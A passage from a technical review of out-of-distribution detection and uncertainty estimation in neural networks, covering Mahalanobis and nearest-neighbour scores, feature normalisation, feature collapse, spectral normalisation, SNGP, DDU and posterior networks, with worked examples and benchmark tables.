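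On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 94.6% over five OOD sets, against 86.5% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network. On ImageNet, the averages were 84.4% and 55.5%, but the energy score, which needs only the logits, reached 86.2%. The ImageNet results for nearest-neighbour distance ranged from 74.1% on photographs of places to 97.4% on textures.

The main drawback is storage. The table compares the methods for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 2,048 features, at four bytes per number. The last column gives the number of multiplications per query after the forward pass.

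| Method | Assumed shape | What it stores | Size | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Gaussian classes, one shared covariance | 1,000 means, 1 matrix | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | As above, plus one overall Gaussian | 1,001 means, 2 matrices | 42 MB | 10 million |
| Gaussian discriminant | Gaussian classes, separate covariances | 1,000 means, 1,000 matrices | 17 GB | 4 billion |
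| Nearest neighbour | None | Every training vector | 10 GB | 3 billion |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% sample | None | 1% of the vectors | 105 MB | 26 million |

The count for Mahalanobis distance applies if the developer transforms the class means by Σ^(−1/2) in advance. Each query then needs the same transformation once, plus 1,000 Euclidean distance calculations. The nearest-neighbour counts are for exhaustive search, and approximate search needs far fewer operations.

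Measured times depend heavily on the software. Sun and colleagues report 7.0 milliseconds per image for softmax confidence, 10.3 for nearest neighbours with the full training set and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance. By the count above, Mahalanobis distance should need less computation than nearest neighbours, so its longer time probably comes from the implementation. Keeping only 1% of the training vectors and reducing k to 10 cut the nearest-neighbour time to 7.0 milliseconds and barely changed its accuracy.

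### Feature length

Sun and colleagues found that their method depended on dividing each feature vector by its length. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, omitting this step raised the false positive rate, the share of OOD images accepted as familiar, by 61 percentage points.

The length of a feature vector matters because training changes it. In *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) observed that nearly all inputs have similar features before training. Each training step moves an input's features by an amount that depends on its similarity to the training examples. The features of familiar inputs move far from the starting point, while those of most OOD inputs stay near it. Huang and colleagues used the distance from that point as a score, with a short distance indicating an unfamiliar input. But long feature vectors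 can also be far from one another, which explains why familiar images may look isolated without a correction for length.

The same problem affects Mahalanobis distance. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) asked why the method works well on some ImageNet models and badly on others of similar accuracy. On NINCO, a set of OOD photographs cleaned of ImageNet objects, its false positive rate was 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with another, SwinV2, even though SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier. The method assumes that features are Gaussian with a shared covariance, in which case their lengths would vary little within a class, but in SwinV2 they varied widely both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors got low distances whether or not they were OOD. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector accepted many of them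 as in-distribution.

To fix this, they replace z with z/‖z‖ for both training and test inputs, then estimate the means and covariance as before. This also made the classes' spreads more alike. In SwinV2, a measure of how far the class variances differed from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The table gives false positive rates, averaged over five OOD sets, for four of the 44 models they tested and for all 44 together.

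| Model | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 46.5% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| EVA02-L | 27.0% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| Average of 44 models | 52.7% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalisation helped all but three of the models. Two of the exceptions are vision transformers trained with the augreg recipe, and their feature lengths were already regular. The ResNet-50 row suggests that part of the advantage Sun and colleagues found for nearest neighbours came from normalisation, because their method normalises its features and the standard Mahalanobis score does not. Relative Mahalanobis distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9% on average, perhaps because its subtraction had already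 removed some of the effect of length.

Full normalisation discards any information in a feature vector's length. Janiak and colleagues treat it as one setting of an adjustable transformation, z/‖z‖^β. Vectors of length 4 and 16 keep their lengths at β = 0, become 2 and 4 at β = 0.5, and both become 1 at β = 1. The best β differed between models and datasets, so they choose it from two properties of the familiar features: how many directions the features vary in locally, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. This typically did better than a fixed β, but the choice of model still mattered. The false positive rate was 25.3% for a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 45.5% for a smaller one trained only on ImageNet. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of which models would do well.

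*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) keeps the normalised distance and adds the variance of the distances to all the classes. A familiar image is usually near one class and far from the rest. With three classes, squared distances of (4, 20, 20) and (4, 6, 8) have the same minimum, but their variances are 57 and 2.7, so the method scores the second input as less familiar. Kim and Yoon report the best results among the methods they compared on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their theory assumes that all class means are equally far apart. For 1,000 classes this requires at least 999 features, but a standard vision transformer has only 768. The added term may also penalise familiar but ambiguous inputs, such as a stroke between a 1 and a 7, which is close to two classes.

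### Why a density is not a distance

With one shared covariance, the distance to a class and the log density of that class rank inputs identically. With separate covariances, the rankings can differ because the density also depends on the volume over which a class is spread. Suppose two equally common classes lie far apart in a two-dimensional feature space, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 in every direction. Without the common factor π_c, the density is 1/(2π · 9) = 0.018 at the centre of the wide class and e⁻²/(2π) = 0.022 at two standard deviations from the centre of the narrow class. By density, the centre of the wide class is therefore the less familiar input, although its Mahalanobis distance is 0 and the other input's is 2.

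A density also depends on the coordinates. If a feature has a standard normal distribution, its density at the mean is 0.40. Multiplying the feature by 10 lowers that to 0.04, although only the scale has changed. Mahalanobis distance stays the same, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Rescaling a whole feature space multiplies every density by the same constant, so it preserves the ranking of points by density, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter that ranking. If x is standard normal, its density is 0.40 at x = 0 and 0.24 at x = −1. The density of y = eˣ at the same two points is 0.40 and 0.66, so the order reverses.

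Densities from different networks are not on a common scale, because each network has its own feature coordinates. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of a digit dataset and found that feature density rose with the amount of data while softmax entropy stayed about the same. This is the pattern one would hope for if density measures epistemic uncertainty and entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, but some of the rise in density could come from a change of scale between networks.

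A point of high density can also be atypical. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, the density is highest at the centre, where it is e⁵⁰⁰ times its value at a typical point. Yet about 95% of points lie between 30.2 and 33.0 units from the centre, and practically none lie within 25, because the much larger volume farther out outweighs the lower density. An input exactly at a class mean would therefore be unlike any training example, but all the Gaussian scores based on the nearest class would rate it as highly familiar. A detector could also flag unusually small distances, but these methods treat a smaller distance to the nearest class as a sign of greater familiarity.

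## Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

Distance-aware networks are designed to prevent feature collapse by limiting how much they can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. The best-known examples, from 2020 and 2021, often detect unfamiliar images well. But their published settings are too loose to guarantee this, and experiments without the constraint suggest that the architecture may matter more than the constraint.

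### How a classifier discards distance

Suppose a problem has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show that good classification can harm OOD detection. A network loses no accuracy if it computes x₁ and ignores x₂. Feature collapse then occurs because the input (1, 1000), which is 1,000 standard deviations from the training data, has the same feature as the ordinary input (1, 0).

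The usual demonstration is the two-moons dataset, in which each class forms a crescent and the two crescents interlock. A point's class depends only on which side of the curved boundary it is on. A network can therefore discard the point's position along the boundary and its distance from the crescents, and so may map a point far from both crescents to the same region of feature space as one of the classes. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a feature density to a small network trained on 2,000 such points. With residual connections and spectral normalisation, both explained below, the density was high only near the crescents. In a network with neither, the density did not separate the crescents from the empty plane. Entropy was high only along the boundary, both for a softmax network and for an ensemble of three.

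*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test with a network trained on two round clusters of points. The network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, which moved a marked point from an empty region onto one of the classes.

A related pattern, neural collapse, appears late in training, when a classifier makes almost no errors on its training set but its loss is still falling. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, list four signs of it:

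- The features of each class contract towards the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread as far apart as possible.
- The weights of the output layer line up with the class means.
- The classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

Neural collapse concerns training images, while feature collapse can affect any two different inputs. Neural collapse does not imply feature collapse, because a network trained on digits could map its training images to ten points and still map a picture of a shirt elsewhere. But a network that has contracted its classes has discarded most of the differences between images of the same class, and an unfamiliar image may differ from familiar ones mainly in those same ways.

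Jimenez and Katzfuss measure the contraction by dividing the variance within classes by the total variance, and they treat a ratio below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. For two equally common classes with means of −5 and 5 and a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 1/26, or about 0.04.

### Limits on shrinking and stretching

Let h be the function that turns an input into features. A two-sided Lipschitz condition, also called bi-Lipschitz, requires that for any two inputs x and x′

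L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

with L₁ greater than zero. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because inputs that are far apart must get features that are some distance apart. The upper bound prevents tiny changes to an input from having large effects. It isn't enough by itself, since a function that maps every input to the same point satisfies it.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, get both bounds from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. A residual block computes x + g(x). Suppose g never stretches a distance by more than a factor c. The difference between two outputs is

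(x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second bracket is at most c times as long as the first. If it points the same way, the total length is at most (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖. If it points the opposite way, the total is at least (1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖. Each block therefore scales distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c, and the factors multiply from block to block. Ten blocks give these limits:

| c | Smallest scaling factor | Largest scaling factor |
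|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 10⁻¹³ | 795 |
| 3 | No guarantee | About 1 million |
| 6 | No guarantee | About 280 million |

Even c = 0.5 gives only a weak guarantee, since two pairs of inputs with the same input distance could have feature distances that differ by a factor of 59,000. At c = 1 the lower bound disappears, because g(x) = −x is then allowed and the block outputs zero for every input.

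Spectral normalisation is the usual way to control c. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases distances, so the spectral norm also limits how much the whole layer can stretch them. After each training step, the method estimates the norm and, if it exceeds c, scales the weights down until the norm equals c. If the norm is 9 and c is 6, every weight shrinks by a third.

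The published settings don't satisfy the theorem. Liu and colleagues use c = 6 for their image network, and Mukhoti and colleagues chose 3 for a digit classifier by cross-validation. Liu and colleagues explain that a small c harms accuracy by pushing each block towards copying its input. They recommend the smallest value that preserves accuracy. They also note that the method controls the norm of convolutional layers imprecisely and that other layers can rescale distances. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers in trained residual networks could stretch distances by up to about 12 times. They extended spectral normalisation to these layers, which bounds the stretching but doesn't restore the lower bound.

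The small number of features is another obstacle. A small colour photograph contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while the Wide ResNet in these experiments produces 640 features. No continuous function can map every point of a 3,072-dimensional space to a different point in 640 dimensions, so a positive lower bound cannot hold for all possible images. It could hold for a smaller set, such as natural photographs, and Liu and colleagues cite research showing that large reductions in dimension can preserve distances. But an unfamiliar input may lie outside that set. Hofman and colleagues call such a network "approximately bi-Lipschitz", which describes an aim more than a proven property.

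### Class centres and a gradient penalty

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), the method of the 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax layer with one centre, or centroid, for each class. For a new input x, it works as follows:

1. Compute the features f(x) and multiply them by a learned matrix W_c for each class c.
2. Compare the result with the class's centroid e_c, which has n dimensions: K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).
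3. Predict the class with the largest K_c, and treat a low value of that K_c as high uncertainty.

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.01 per dimension gives K_c = 0.61, and a difference of 0.09 gives K_c = 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the K_c don't have to sum to one, so they can all be close to zero, which indicates that no class fits.

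During training, the loss pushes K_c towards 1 for the correct class and towards 0 for the others, and each centroid follows a moving average of its class's features. To discourage feature collapse, the loss also includes a gradient penalty:

λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient measures how quickly the sum of the similarities changes as the input changes. The penalty is zero when the gradient has length 1 and grows when the network is too flat or too steep. On the two moons dataset, the uncertainty estimates were much worse without the penalty, or with a version that penalized only steepness.

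Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why this works "speculative", because the gradient concerns only one direction at each point. For example, the function that returns x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere but does not depend on x₂.

DUQ was also hard to train on larger problems. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, although Liu and colleagues reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports failures with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and suggests that the gradient penalty was the cause. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation made training possible, but the results still varied widely between runs. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces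 the penalty with a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out a further difficulty with ambiguous inputs. A digit halfway between two centroids is far from both, so it can get the same score as an unfamiliar image.

### A Gaussian-process output

Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), also bases uncertainty on distance but changes the output layer. A Gaussian process predicts from similarity to the training points, and its variance rises towards a fixed level as an input moves away from them. With one noise-free training point and the similarity function exp(−d²/2), where d is distance in feature space, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²). It is 0 at the training point, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

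An exact Gaussian process needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, which is impractical for large datasets. SNGP approximates it in these steps:

1. Train a residual network with spectral normalisation after each step.
2. Pass its features through 1,024 fixed random cosine functions to get a vector Φ, and learn output weights that turn Φ into logits.
3. During the last pass through the training data, build a covariance matrix for the output weights of each class. Inputs whose Φ points in a direction that the training data rarely reached get a higher variance.
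4. For a new input, compute the mean and variance of each logit, draw ten sets of logits and average their softmax probabilities.

The ten draws use only the output of a single forward pass, so they add little computation.

In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that because the approximation uses a fixed number of cosine functions, its variance shrinks as the training set grows, even in regions without data. This makes the variance a less reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty. In a one-dimensional example, SNGP's uncertainty in an empty region was high after training on 1,000 points, but after training on a million it was as low as it was near the data. Their alternative, DUE, approximates the Gaussian process with a small set of learned reference points, and its uncertainty in the empty region stayed high. Ten reference points were enough for CIFAR-10, and the network ran only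 3% slower than one with a softmax.

They also found that a Gaussian-process output can encourage feature collapse if nothing constrains the features. The Gaussian process's training loss includes the log determinant of the matrix of similarities between training points, which falls as the features become more alike. For two points with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². It drops from 1.21 when k = 0 to 0.21 when the features coincide and k = 1, so the network can lower this part of the loss by moving the points together.

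### A density fitted after training

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers were needed. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax, then fits the class Gaussians described in the previous section. They treat an input as unfamiliar if its density falls below a threshold set from the training data. Otherwise, they use the softmax entropy to decide whether it is ambiguous.

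They also changed the network to preserve more of the input. Where a standard residual network reduces the size of an image, its shortcut keeps only the top-left pixel of each 2 × 2 patch, so they averaged all four pixels instead. They replaced the ReLU with a version that multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 rather than setting them to zero.

### Early comparisons with ensembles

SNGP and DDU both matched or beat deep ensembles in their original tests, using a fraction of the compute. Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with an ensemble of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the OOD set, the area under the precision-recall curve was 99.0% for SNGP and 96.4% for the ensemble. With CIFAR-100, it was 90.5% for SNGP and 88.8% for the ensemble. SNGP took 6.3 milliseconds per image, and the ensemble took 38.1. The ensemble was slightly more accurate (96.6% versus 95.9%).

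SNGP did less well when Mukhoti and colleagues ran it themselves. Its AUROC for house numbers was 94.0%, slightly below plain softmax entropy and well below an ensemble of five. Part of the discrepancy may come from the choice of score. Mukhoti and colleagues scored SNGP by the entropy of its predictions, while Liu and colleagues scored every model by its vacuity, using the exponential of each logit as the evidence. Vacuity may put ordinary networks at a disadvantage, because their training doesn't fix the overall level of the logits.

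DDU's advantage over an ensemble of five was largest for a CIFAR-100 network tested on house numbers, where its AUROC was 87.5% and the ensemble's was 79.5%. On TinyImageNet, both scored about 83%.

Mukhoti and colleagues also used the density to choose which images to label next, which tests more directly whether more data would help. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took 160 labelled digits with DDU, 245 with softmax entropy, and 155 with the mutual information of an ensemble of three networks. They then made a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels using DDU, but peaked at 50% using softmax entropy, which tends to select ambiguous digits.

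### Whether the constraint is what helps

These successes don't show that preserving distance was the cause. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks with and without spectral normalisation and measured the AUROC of the feature density for both. VGG-16 is an older design without residual connections.

| Network | Training data | OOD set | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
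| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.3% | 89.6% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 75.7% | 76.0% |

Spectral normalisation helped by 5 points in one case and by less than 2 in the others. Mukhoti and colleagues describe the difference as minimal and suggest that the residual connections account for most of the benefit. The gap between the two designs fits that explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the connections, because the networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy. A cleaner test would remove the connections from a Wide ResNet and change nothing else.

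The same confounding affects the most dramatic result in the 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. An earlier Gaussian-process method distinguished CIFAR-10 from house numbers no better than chance (49.8%) without the constraint, but reached 95.9% with it. However, the unconstrained version used a VGG network and the constrained one a Wide ResNet. In the table above, that change of architecture alone adds almost 7 points on the same pair of datasets.

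The best evidence for spectral normalisation comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested it and a Gaussian-process output separately and together on the same architecture. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and house numbers as the OOD set, the area under the precision-recall curve was 88.2% for the ordinary network, 87.9% with spectral normalisation only, 87.6% with the Gaussian-process output only and 92.3% with both. Only the combination improved on the ordinary network, as their theory predicts. But these networks used c = 6, so the theorem's lower bound can't explain the gain.

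Spectral normalisation may help in some other way. In Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, it raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 77.4% to 85.4% when the score was softmax entropy, and made no difference when the score was feature-space density. Softmax entropy doesn't measure distance from the training data, so the benefit here did not depend on a distance-based score.

### Reading an earlier layer

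Jimenez and Katzfuss leave the trained network alone and look for a layer where collapse hasn't yet happened. In their illustration, a network trained on cats and dogs sees a mouse. By the last hidden layer, the mouse has almost the same features as a cat, but an earlier layer still separates them. Their probabilistic skip connection uses that earlier layer:

1. At each layer, compute the ratio of within-class variance to total variance, and the accuracy of a simple classifier that picks the nearest class mean.
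2. Choose the layer with the highest accuracy among those whose ratio is above 0.2. If the ratio is very close to 0.2, combine the layers on either side of the collapse.
3. Compress the chosen features, because early layers can contain very many.
4. Fit a distance-aware model to them, such as a Gaussian process or DDU's Gaussians.

Jimenez and Katzfuss report that this method matches or exceeds methods that retrain the network, and that a VGG-16 with the added connection performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation. If so, neither residual connections nor a constraint on training is necessary, because the missing information is available earlier in the same forward pass.

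The ratio is only a proxy, because a layer can keep images within a training class distinct and still discard the differences that set an unfamiliar image apart. In the two-input example, a layer that keeps x₁ exactly and drops x₂ maps (1, 1000) and (1, 0) to the same feature, yet its ratio is about 0.36, well above the cutoff.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) also looks beyond the final features. It finds that an image's path through the layers of a vision model provides complementary evidence about whether the image is familiar.

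### Transformers and pretrained features

Researchers have tended to assume that the features of large pretrained networks preserve distance. Liu and colleagues did so when they used BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort requests to a chatbot. They set c to 0.95 but applied it to only one layer near the output, because they judged that pretraining already preserved distance and that constraining the transformer layers might do harm. SNGP detected requests outside the chatbot's 150 services with an AUROC of 96.9%, compared with 94.1% for the Gaussian-process output alone and 89.7% for the ordinary network.

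Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, also assume that pretraining has prevented collapse, in their case in a vision transformer. They add two layers whose weights are random variables and use spectral normalisation to limit how much these layers can stretch distances, but they don't enforce a lower bound. Their method draws 50 samples for each image, so its uncertainty is not a single-pass signal.

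Combining the transformer's uncertainty with a nearest-neighbour score can identify training images with wrong labels. When 15% of the labels had been swapped between similar images, this method found more than 93% of the errors, an improvement of over 7% on nearest-neighbour methods. But a mislabelled image usually looks like the other training images, so this result provides little evidence about whether the transformer separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

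### Whether input distance is worth preserving

Even a network that satisfied the two-sided condition perfectly would preserve pixel distances between images, which often have little to do with meaning. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 tall, with each pixel either 0 or 1. Moving it one pixel to the side changes 40 pixels, a distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Adding an eight-pixel bar at the top turns it into a 7, a distance of only √8 ≈ 2.8, so by pixel distance the shifted 1 is less familiar than the 7.

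Liu and colleagues reply that the relevant distance should be semantically meaningful, such as similarity of meaning between sentences. They argue that the two bounds encourage this, because the upper bound limits sensitivity to meaningless changes and the lower bound keeps the network from ignoring meaningful ones. But their proof for residual blocks doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change. It compares x with x + g(x), so the distance it preserves is the distance between inputs to the first block. Van Amersfoort and colleagues concede in their 2021 paper that distance between raw inputs is less meaningful for images.

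Liu and colleagues also give a worst-case argument for distance awareness. They look for the prediction with the lowest maximum loss, because the true labels could be anything outside the training distribution. With two classes and squared error, a prediction of 90/10 has a loss of 0.02 if the first class is correct and 1.62 if the second is, while 50/50 has a loss of 0.5 either way. The safest policy is therefore to use the network's predictions on familiar inputs and predict equal probabilities everywhere else.

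This policy requires a way to tell whether an input is familiar, but pixel distance isn't necessarily a good one. The policy also discards useful predictions under covariate shift. A blurry photograph of a dog, for example, would get equal probabilities for every class even though the network's answer may well be right.

No general rule can settle which distances matter, as the input (1, 1000) shows. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) observe that if x₂ is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 is alarming and the network should flag it. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the network can rightly ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so the developer has to decide. Convolutional layers, for example, build in the assumption that an object's position matters little, which helps a network recognise the shifted 1 but makes pixel distances harder to preserve.

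## Turning feature density into evidence

Like an evidential network, a posterior network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, but it computes the evidence from the density of training features. The evidence therefore falls towards zero for inputs whose features are far from those of the training data. It also depends on the number of feature dimensions and their scale, so it isn't a count of training examples.

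### A limited budget of evidence

Nothing in an ordinary evidential network limits the evidence for inputs unlike the training data. Suppose the evidence for a class is exp(2z), where z is a feature that stayed between 0 and 1 in training. The evidence never exceeds 7.4 on the training data, but at z = 10 it is 485 million. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, point out that the evidence added up over all possible inputs can be far larger than the number of training examples. Their alternative sets the Dirichlet parameters to

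αₖ = 1 + Nₖ · p(z | k)

The evidence for class k at a point z in feature space is Nₖ · p(z | k), where Nₖ is the number of training examples in class k and p(z | k) is the density of that class's features at z. Because a density integrates to one, the evidence for each class totals Nₖ over the whole feature space, so more evidence in one region means less in another. Charpentier and colleagues call Nₖ a certainty budget and the product a pseudo-count.

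With three classes of 5,000 examples each, densities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0 at z give pseudo-counts of 50, 10 and 0, so the parameters are (51, 11, 1) and the vacuity is 0.05. An ambiguous stroke with densities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0 gets (51, 51, 1), which means there is a lot of evidence, split evenly between two classes. Far from the data, all three densities are close to zero, so the output approaches the flat Dirichlet (1, 1, 1) without needing OOD examples in training.

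### Encoder, flow and loss

The network computes the pseudo-counts in three steps:

1. An encoder, such as a convolutional network, reduces the image to a short feature vector z, often with fewer than 20 numbers. Charpentier and colleagues call the space of these vectors the latent space.
2. A batch normalisation layer rescales the features, which keeps them in the region where the densities are not close to zero.
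3. A separate density model for each class, called a normalising flow, gives p(z | k).

A normalising flow builds a complicated density from a simple one. It applies an invertible function g to z, looks up the result in a standard normal density p₀, and corrects for the change in volume:

p(z) = p₀(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|

In one dimension, g(z) = 2z gives a density at zero of 0.40 · 2 = 0.80. The factor of 2 keeps the total probability at one. Charpentier and colleagues mostly use radial flows, which push points away from a learned centre or pull them towards it. Each class's flow needs about 80 parameters, compared with 138 million for a VGG-16 encoder.

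The encoder and the flows train together on the loss

L = E_Q[−log p_y] − λ · H(Q)

where Q is the predicted Dirichlet, y is the true class and H(Q) is the differential entropy of Q. The first term rewards evidence for the right class, and the second keeps Q from becoming too narrow. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001.

On readings from an electric motor, with two of the eleven classes held out as OOD data, the area under the precision-recall curve was 88.7% for the full method and 31.2% without the flows. Replacing the loss with ordinary cross-entropy gave 82.6%, and fitting the flows to an already trained encoder gave 71.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the flows' normalised density.

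### One density for classes, numbers and counts

A separate flow for every class becomes expensive when there are many classes, and the formula doesn't apply to regression. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, use a single density for all the training features and separate the amount of evidence from the prediction:

n = B · p(z)

αₖ = 1 + n · χₖ

An ordinary softmax layer outputs the class probabilities χₖ. B is the certainty budget for the whole dataset. With three classes, n = 27 and χ = (0.9, 0.1, 0), the parameters are (25.3, 3.7, 1).

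The same rule covers any distribution in the exponential family, a group that includes the normal distribution and the Poisson distribution for counts. The network predicts a value χ, and the final estimate is an average of χ and a default value, weighted by n and by the strength of the default:

χ_post = (n₀ · χ₀ + n · χ) / (n₀ + n)

For hourly bike rentals, Charpentier and colleagues set both χ₀ and n₀ to 1, which is equivalent to having observed one hour with one rental. If the network predicts 200 rentals, the estimate is 198 when n = 99 but 3 when n = 0.01, so the developer's default largely determines the forecast for unfamiliar hours.

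In regression, the network outputs a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, as in Amini and colleagues' work, but one pseudo-count n sets two of its parameters, with ν = n and α = n/2. The network can no longer change ν and β together without affecting the likelihood. But the epistemic variance is now the aleatoric variance divided by n, so an n that is ten times too large makes the epistemic variance ten times too small.

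### Whether a pseudo-count is a count

A density is an amount per unit of volume, so Nₖ · p(z | k) is roughly the number of training examples in a region of volume 1 around z. This number depends on the region's size relative to the spread of the features. With a standard normal density, a typical example lies at a squared distance from the mean equal to the number of dimensions. Here are the pseudo-counts for a class with 5,000 examples whose features have this density.

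| Latent dimensions | At the peak | At a typical training example | At the peak, with half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 796 | 293 | 3,183 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.0 | 1,290 |
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.0000007 | 135 |

All the entries describe the same 5,000 examples. The choice of dimension also affects the predictions. If there are ten classes and only the correct one has any evidence, its probability at the peak is 99% in 2 dimensions, 70% in 6 and 10% in 16, which is no better than a random guess.

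The 2021 paper by Charpentier and colleagues deals with this by increasing the budget B with the number of latent dimensions, which they found helps the density cover larger volumes. In the table's example, a pseudo-count of 20 at the peak in 16 dimensions would require a budget of 49 million for 5,000 examples. Increasing the budget may well make the score more useful, but the budget is then a scaling constant.

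If the encoder were fixed, doubling the training set would double every pseudo-count, as it should. But the encoder is trained too, and Shen and colleagues showed that the loss has a fixed target for the evidence. With λ = 0.00001, the target is 100,000 units for every training image, more than the 60,000 images in all of CIFAR-10.

The encoder can approach this target by packing each class into a smaller volume. With 5,000 examples and 6 dimensions, a standard deviation of 0.24 within the class gives a pseudo-count of 100,000 at the peak. With 50,000 examples, a standard deviation of 0.36 gives the same pseudo-count, so a 50% wider cluster cancels a tenfold increase in data. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent this packing, because it fixes the overall spread of each feature but not the spread within each class. If the overall variance of each feature is 1, a standard deviation of 0.24 means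 that only 6% of the variance is within classes, below the 20% that Jimenez and Katzfuss treat as a sign of collapse. The loss can therefore encourage a contraction that makes unfamiliar inputs hard to detect.

Charpentier and colleagues also propose an ensemble that adds up its members' evidence, which creates another problem for interpreting evidence as counts. Five identical networks would produce five times the evidence of one, even though they were all trained on the same examples.

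### Detection results

In the original tests, posterior networks detected OOD data better than prior networks that used random noise as OOD training data. With MNIST as the training data, posterior networks had an area under the precision-recall curve of 94.6% for Japanese characters and 97.2% for clothing, compared with 53.8% and 72.2% for a reverse-KL prior network. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, a VGG-16 encoder and house numbers as the OOD test set, the posterior network scored 77.7%, the prior network 49.4% and dropout 53.6%. Noise is a poor substitute for real images, so the prior networks were at a disadvantage. When Charpentier and colleagues used clothing as the MNIST prior network's OOD training data, its score for Japanese characters rose to 78.1%.

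Charpentier and colleagues tested the posterior network with four encoders on CIFAR-10. With each one, the highest class probability separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images better than the total evidence did, by 2.5 to 14.5 points. The class probability reflects how the evidence is divided among the classes and also how much there is, since it moves towards 10% as evidence runs out.

In its own paper, the natural posterior network did about as well as the posterior network. Its evidence scored 77.8% at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 79.2% for the posterior network and 82.5% for an ensemble. Its clearest gain was in regression. When the network was trained to estimate depth in indoor photographs, its epistemic score reached 93.2% at detecting outdoor driving scenes, compared with 84.9% for dropout and 62.7% for Amini and colleagues' method, although its depth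 error was slightly larger than that method's (29.7 cm against 28.9 cm).

Shen and colleagues later compared both networks with belief matching, which uses the same kind of loss but takes its evidence directly from the network's output. The table shows AUROC with mutual information as the score, averaged over their four OOD sets.

| Method | Source of evidence | Latent dimensions (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
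|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | Network output | 6, 12 | 94.3% | 70.6% |
| Posterior network | One density per class | 6, 12 | 91.8% | 67.3% |
| Natural posterior network | One density | 16, 16 | 20.0% | 48.7% |

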